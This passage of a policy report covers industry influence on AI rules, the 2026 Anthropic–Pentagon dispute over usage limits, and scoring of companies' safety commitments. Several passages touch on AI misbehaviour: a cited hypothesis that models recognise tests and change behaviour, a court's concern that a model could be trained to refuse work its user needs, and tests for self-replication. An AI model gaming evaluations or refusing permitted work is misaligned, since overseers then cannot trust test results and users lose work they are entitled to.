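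These arguments mostly concern different decisions. Companies' knowledge helps work out how to carry out a measure and what it would cost, but it gives them no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. In the EU code, for example, developers could explain what it takes to protect a model from criminal gangs or from foreign intelligence services, but people who answer to the public should decide whether protection from criminals is enough. A convenor can therefore involve companies closely in decisions about implementation and cost and keep them at a distance from decisions about acceptable risk, although the convenor and the companies will often disagree about which kind a decision is.

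### How companies influence policy in Washington

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about industry influence on US policy for general-purpose AI. They spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and people at American, European and British civil society organisations. They showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

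| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Examples the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would cost America its race with China; promoting companies' own safety policies as the default |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research centres; lending computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data; publicising favourable uses |
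| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Companies can use the most common channel of influence before anyone has written a draft. A policy executive at a European think tank said this very early stage might be the most important because it determines what a draft law looks like. The White House accord is an extreme case because Zuckerberg circulated the first draft himself.

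Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought rules hardly matter as a barrier to entry when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which outcomes count as capture.

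The sample was small and not random. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, who might have described the lobbying from the inside or defended it. The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, but not how much it changed any policy. The study also left out ways industry influence could benefit the public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are harsher in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and accuse governments of complicity.

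### The EU expert group and its red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines, which it published in April 2019. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 company employees among the 52 members, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Members from lobby associations brought the industry's total to 26, half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

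The group asked two members to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and disguised AI systems.

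According to Metzinger, many industry representatives then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final version contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable". It refers instead to "concerns" and "tensions", and to trade-offs that people should weigh and document. A company that sold a citizen-scoring system would have broken the guidelines if they had kept the red lines, but under the final version it could argue that it had weighed the tension and recorded its reasons.

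Other participants broadly supported Metzinger's account. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC considered the group too dominated by industry, and said the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls working with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final text, and shares his disappointment. All three wanted a stronger text, and these sources include no public account from the industry members who opposed the red lines.

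Academics, rather than industry, reportedly pushed for one of the deletions. The draft had a section on long-term risks, including systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if it stayed. In the footnote that replaced it, some members considered superintelligence a possible long-term risk and many others thought this unrealistic. For a guideline on AGI this was probably the most important deletion, and giving companies fewer seats might not have prevented it. Bergmann, by contrast, had helped to write the red lines while working for a company.

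Metzinger (2019) told a European Parliament panel that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". But in an article from about the same time, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject. The EU AI Act later banned social scoring, so one of the red lines returned in a stronger form when legislators wrote the text.

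### Recognising ethics washing

Metzinger said he had seen "ethics washing", by which he meant companies conducting an ethical debate to postpone or prevent regulation. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reports his warning that companies were funding academic research to create an illusion of action. He thought politicians, too, sometimes used ethics as a substitute for regulation.

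The expert group's timetable gives this some support. Its second task was to recommend laws, but the group paused that discussion in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. The delay suited companies that opposed new laws, whether or not any of them had planned it.

A company may also make a weak promise sincerely, because the science is immature or its lawyers are cautious. A drafter can therefore tell little about the company's motive from the wording of the promise, and has to look at the company's related actions.

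Private lobbying is probably the best evidence of what a company wants from regulation. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If a company promises outside audits while its lobbyists try to remove audits from a bill, it seems to be offering the promise in place of a legal requirement. The company may still honestly object to the bill's details, so the drafter should check whether it proposed a workable alternative.

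A company's commitments are stronger evidence of sincerity when they require it to give something up, such as by delaying a profitable release, than when they only promise what it already does. By this test, Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 is moderate evidence, since the law brought penalties but largely required safety frameworks of a kind the company already published.

Finally, a drafter can offer to make the promise firmer. If a company says an annual audit is impossible because there are too few qualified auditors, the drafter can suggest a later deadline. A sincere company should usually accept once the drafter has dealt with its practical objection. A company that keeps finding new objections is more likely to be ethics washing. A bill containing the steps in the White House accord would be a good test of all six signatories' sincerity.

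### Lobbying and election spending in 2026

Companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying the US government. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found from these disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

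According to Fortune (2026), Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI also had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, though not all of them work on AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

Election spending is larger still, at more than $180 million ahead of the November midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The money came from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and from individuals including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. In 2024, experts described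 donations and gifts as an important channel of influence in only four of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, a ranking that is now out of date.

The donors do not all want the same thing. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter lobbying on subjects that included AI safety standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that this would renew accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance.

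These figures show how much companies care about the rules, but not what their spending achieved. The main implication for a convenor is that a company that loses an argument during drafting can pursue it in Congress or at the next election, while most charities and academics cannot.

### What competitors may agree among themselves

Antitrust law also limits what companies can write into a guideline together. It restricts agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit what they supply. Courts condemn some of these agreements automatically and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. If three developers agreed on a common test for help with biological weapons, they would have a good argument that customers lose little. An agreement to wait six months between releases would limit the supply of new models, even if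 safety was the motive.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States.

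The plaintiffs object only to a private agreement among competitors. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The companies may reply that public expressions of support are not an agreement. If the lawsuit succeeded, negotiating a joint limit on development without government involvement would become much riskier for companies.

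Amodei had foreseen the problem in the essay and asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. They could both be right about different kinds of cooperation, since companies can already publish their safety methods without agreeing to any limits.

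Politicians were divided over an antitrust exemption for AI companies. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass one through Congress, while Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the request as a ruse.

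However, legal uncertainty also discourages more modest cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more on security. The uncertainty exists partly because the government withdrew its 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. CEI, a free-market research group, has asked the FTC and the Justice Department to cover AI safety in the new guidelines they are considering.

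In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. One position it put to them was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The Chamber also asked its experts what the government's new guidelines on cooperation between competitors should address, and several called first for safe harbours, meaning kinds of cooperation that regulators promise not to challenge. Such guidance seems a better starting point than an exemption, because it could make clear that companies may share test methods and warnings about attacks, without allowing them to decide together how fast to release products. However, it would not protect them from private lawsuits, as an exemption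 could.

For now, a convenor can reduce the risk by having a government or another independent body write the text, keeping prices and release plans out of the meetings, and having a competition lawyer attend. The White House accord mostly avoids the problem because each company makes promises only about its own models.

### Safeguards and what they cost

An independent chair keeps companies from controlling the agenda and the first draft, but has less direct experience of frontier models. The chairs of the EU code had to make up for this in separate workshops with developers. A convenor who holds such meetings should publish a detailed record of them, though this will probably make developers speak less freely.

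Seats for public-interest groups only help if someone pays the people who fill them. Funding ten people to work half-time for a year, at a full-time cost of $100,000 each, would take $500,000, or about a fifteenth of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in one quarter. Choosing the ten people is harder, because whoever chooses them can influence the outcome. If a government pays them, they may hesitate to criticise it. Letting consumer, labour and scientific organisations nominate their own representatives would reduce this problem but take longer.

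Publishing comments is fairly cheap and brings in evidence that companies may not offer. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little sign that comments alone let industry overwhelm officials with technical information.

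But officials may still ignore the comments they receive. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which businesses disproportionately influenced final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, in which agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to comments. A convenor should therefore publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main proposals, though this takes much more staff time than putting comments online.

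Some evidence cannot be public, such as details of an unreleased model or of how to bypass a safeguard. A confidential annex solves this but lets companies make arguments that nobody else can answer. Disclosure may also help less as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works well against trade secrecy but poorly when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. This is only a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of six cases, but it is a reason to have independent experts examine important test results. Such experts are expensive and scarce, and many have worked for the companies.

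Publishing each draft, with a list of changes and who asked for them, would have let the public see when and why the expert group dropped its red lines. Members might then have had to defend that decision publicly. The main drawback is delay, since three rounds with two weeks each for comments add six weeks, not counting the time to rewrite. Negotiators may also find it harder to compromise once their positions are public. If there is time for only one round, it should come early, while outsiders can still change what the guideline covers.

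## Agreeing limits on how governments use advanced AI

Governments also buy advanced AI, and they may want fewer limits on its use than the company selling it does. The ethical terms are usually in a contract or in the company's usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of its models. Outsiders seldom see the terms for military customers. Much of what the public knows about them comes from a 2026 dispute in which the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on the use of its model Claude.

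### How a usage policy works

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Automatic safeguards detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Finally, customers agree to the usage policy, the only layer that depends on their honesty.

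Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, depends much more on that promise. Its monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI select and attack people without a human decision.

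Suppose an analyst at the department used Claude Gov to turn location data bought from brokers into profiles of a million Americans. This would probably break the ban on mass surveillance, but Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so it might learn of the breach only from a leak. It could not switch the model off, because it has no access to models running on the department's systems. It could go to court or refuse to supply the next version. The people best placed to catch the analyst work for the government, such as the department's inspector general or congressional committee staff with security clearances.

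A government contract can narrow a company's usage policy by adding exceptions, as Anthropic's did for intelligence work, or override it with a general clause. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. Under that clause, a change in the law, or in how government lawyers read it, changes what the department may do with the model, and the company has no say.

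### What each side wanted

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both prohibitions were in force throughout, and the department recorded no security concern about them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He repeatedly offered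 to help the department move to another supplier.

The department mainly objected to a supplier having "veto power" over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibition. He also said an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

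Michael's complaint about the telephone call was reasonable, because a commander should not have to wait for a supplier's permission during an operation. But it does not show that either prohibition was wrong, since the two sides could have dealt with the problem by writing down the exceptions in advance.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger the department's systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

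### The blacklist and the other developers

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On its face, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting.

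Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which accepted use for all lawful purposes. Altman said the agreement also reflected two principles already in the department's law and policy: a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater".

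Amodei was criticising a competitor, but the wording of such terms does matter. A contract that only requires the department to obey whatever law and policy apply at the time adds little to officials' existing duties. To protect the public against later changes in policy, the contract has to state that the rules are those in force on the date of signing.

The eight companies that agreed in May to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks have presumably accepted the lawful use clause too, since Hegseth's instruction covers all such contracts. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the department expected to finish moving its classified work from Claude to other models by October.

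### Two courts and two rulings

The Department of War had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, technology trade groups and employees of OpenAI and Google were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

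| | Procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Risk in question | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Effect | Blocks this designation, Trump's order to agencies and the wider ban on contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

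Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that Anthropic had not received proper notice. The government had first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but it later dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

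The D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic's motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. He concluded that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

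Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier's "honest and upfront" enforcement of limits. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's concern was reasonable, because a model can fail on a mission even if its developer means no harm. If Anthropic trained the next Claude to avoid certain targeting tasks, officers who relied on it could be in trouble. But every developer shapes its models through training, so under the majority's reasoning the main difference between Anthropic and its competitors is that the competitors signed. The department also tests each new version of Claude before using it, which should catch many, but probably not all, such refusals.

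On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

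Civilian agencies can use Claude again because Lin's ruling blocks Trump's order. In April, even while the government was defending the blacklist in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. News reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model.

### Rules that governments write for themselves

A government can also limit its own use of AI without any company's involvement. In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five principles proposed by an advisory board that included technology executives. Under these principles, the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles give officers and engineers common aims, but an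 outsider cannot sue to enforce them.

The department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, is more specific and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department decides what is appropriate. The wording would allow some weapons that Anthropic's prohibition would not. The department's leaders can also change the emphasis of such rules without repealing them. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth put the section on responsible AI under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

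President Biden's rules covered all national security agencies. The *National Security Memorandum on AI* (Executive Office of the President, 2024) required any use of AI to respect democratic values on transparency, human rights, civil liberties and privacy. The memorandum also had a classified annex. A companion framework prohibited some uses, such as removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

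Biden issued the memorandum to carry out his 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order, which did not automatically cancel the memorandum, but he told officials to review everything done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. It is unclear how much of the memorandum still guides agencies, so drafters would need to check before citing it as a current limit.

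Trump's July 2025 executive order on AI purchasing uses the government's buying power to change the models. Agencies may buy only large language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The budget office had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. The order also calls for contracts that make a supplier pay to remove a model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke these terms.

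Neutrality is at least as hard to define as mass surveillance. Two officials could disagree about whether a model's summary of the abortion debate is neutral, and a company that wants a government contract has a reason to train its model to suit whoever judges it. The *2025 AI Action Plan*, which recommended a neutrality rule for government purchases, also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. Critics could reasonably see that as favouring one side.

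In the purchasing order, the administration accepts that a contract can impose values on a supplier's model, but in the dispute with Anthropic it objects to a supplier using a contract to limit the government. One defence of treating the two cases differently is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. That supports giving the government the final decision on public policy, but it does not follow that a company must sell a product on terms it rejects.

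### What the United States and China said

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase covers AI in general and does not mention weapons.

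US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but neither government has published a commitment that the other could hold it to.

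The White House's written account of Biden's meeting with Xi in November 2024 provides a narrower precedent. According to that account, both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A similar text for other weapons would have to define what it means for a person to be "involved" in a decision. An officer who approves a computer's targets at a rate of one every 20 seconds is involved in every decision but has little time to question any of them.

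### Who should set the limits

The strongest reason to let governments decide is accountability. Voters, legislators and courts can restrain a defence department, however imperfectly, while a company's executives can change its usage policy whenever they choose. In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and no public body had to approve the change. If each supplier set its own limits, soldiers might also have to follow several sets of rules in one operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

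Developers can argue that they often know best where their models fail. People normally expect a manufacturer to say so if it believes its product is unsafe for some purpose, and few would want the law to make it sell the product for that purpose. Governments also interpret the laws that bind them, sometimes in secret, so "lawful" uses may include practices the public has never had a chance to debate.

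These arguments apply differently to Anthropic's two prohibitions. Its argument for the weapons prohibition was mostly about reliability, which tests can help to settle. The department and the company could have agreed on an acceptable error rate, had independent experts measure it, and reopened the question for each new model. Its argument for the surveillance prohibition was mostly about what a democracy should permit. Amodei may be right that the law is out of date, but the public's representatives should decide how much privacy Americans have, just as they should decide how much risk Americans accept.

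That does not mean Anthropic had to help. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises Lin's ruling as a rule that either side may refuse the other's terms, but the government may not use powers unrelated to the deal to punish the supplier for refusing. This rule seems fair in most cases, and it works well while the government has other suppliers, as Hegseth said it did. It would be harder to defend if only one company had a capability the country urgently needed, because that company's refusal would then amount to the veto Hegseth feared.

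The same competition limits what a refusal can achieve. When Anthropic would not drop its prohibitions, the Pentagon turned to companies that accepted any lawful use, so surveillance that the law allows could go ahead with another model. A company can refuse to let its product be used for a practice it considers wrong, but only public law can stop the practice. The White House accord includes no promises about how the government uses the models.

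Congress could settle much of the dispute by deciding whether agencies need a warrant before they use AI to combine purchased data about Americans, and how much human judgment an attack requires. It could also amend the 2018 law so that openly refusing a contract term does not count as a supply chain risk, which is how Henderson already reads it. In Europe, the AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have resolved the Pentagon's dispute.

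Until legislators act, the two sides can write better contracts. They could define mass surveillance by the kind of data and the number of people affected, and list any exceptions in advance so that officials don't have to call the supplier about them. The department's inspector general could check the usage logs and report breaches to Congress, without giving the company access to classified work. The contract should also say how long the supplier must keep the system running after the contract ends. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which would be a sensible starting point.

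## Writing commitments that can be checked, and checking them

Few of the promises AI companies have made include a way to check whether they were kept, so researchers who want to check must first turn the promises into tests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this for the eight commitments the Biden White House negotiated in 2023, then scored all 16 signatories.

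### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The researchers divided each commitment into smaller claims, using the commitment's own words. The pledge to protect model weights became three claims: that the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a program to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff whose jobs require it. Public reporting became seven claims, and the pledge to reward outsiders for finding flaws became two. This produced 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its published documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise. Scoring all 16 companies required 480 judgements.

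Two researchers scored everything independently, and the whole team discussed their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But two people who assigned 1s and 0s at random, in about the same proportions, would agree roughly half the time. The researchers blamed ambiguous wording for much of the disagreement. For example, one commitment includes "protecting children", and Meta earned that point by working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have given Meta a 0 without misreading the commitment.

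The average score was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting documents. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. These six companies were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, but Wang and colleagues also suspect that the commitments better suited the earliest signatories' businesses.

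Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but many got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Public reporting averaged 64%, but scores differed widely between its parts. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five had published the results of safety evaluations.

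Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues' summary reports an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but their detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave 10 companies at zero.

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail, and it may not be allowed to disclose what it tells a government in confidence. Zhang and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills but did not publish the results, so a scorer who used only public documents would have to treat it like a company that ran no tests. Still, at least one company had published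 enough to satisfy each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

The scores are also out of date, because they cover only documents the researchers had gathered by 31 December 2024. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements, so they would probably earn it now. Other scores might now be lower.

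Wang and colleagues draw three lessons for drafters. A commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had reached it. It should fit the company, since a firm that builds on other companies' models has no model weights to guard. It should also let the public check the result, for instance through a report six months after signing that lists what the company did about each promise. Anthropic has published a web page of roughly this kind. Without such evidence, companies tend to overrate their own compliance. Salesforce claimed credit for a program that pays outsiders to find security flaws, but it got no point because it did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

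### Scoring the safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most of the safety frameworks companies promised at Seoul in 2024 are no easier to check than the White House list, though they are much longer. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, compared 12 frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

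The assessment used 65 weighted criteria in four groups, which cover how a company finds risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises the people responsible. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, 50% if it dealt with it moderately well, and 100% if nobody could reasonably ask for more. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". The four groups count equally, so Anthropic's overall score of 34% is the average of its group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

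| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Finding risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
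| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low, but the test is deliberately hard, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The difference is largest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company could adopt them without inventing anything. For risk analysis, the same company would score only 39%, perhaps because good methods do not exist yet.

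The wording of the commitments explains many of the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". An outsider could not show that xAI had broken this promise, because the company decides whether a risk is unjustifiable and may leave the system running even if it is.

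Meta commits more firmly to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If Meta and a competitor each finished a model that could help someone attack a power grid, neither model would be unique, so Meta could argue that its promise does not apply. If the competitor had the same clause, it could argue the same.

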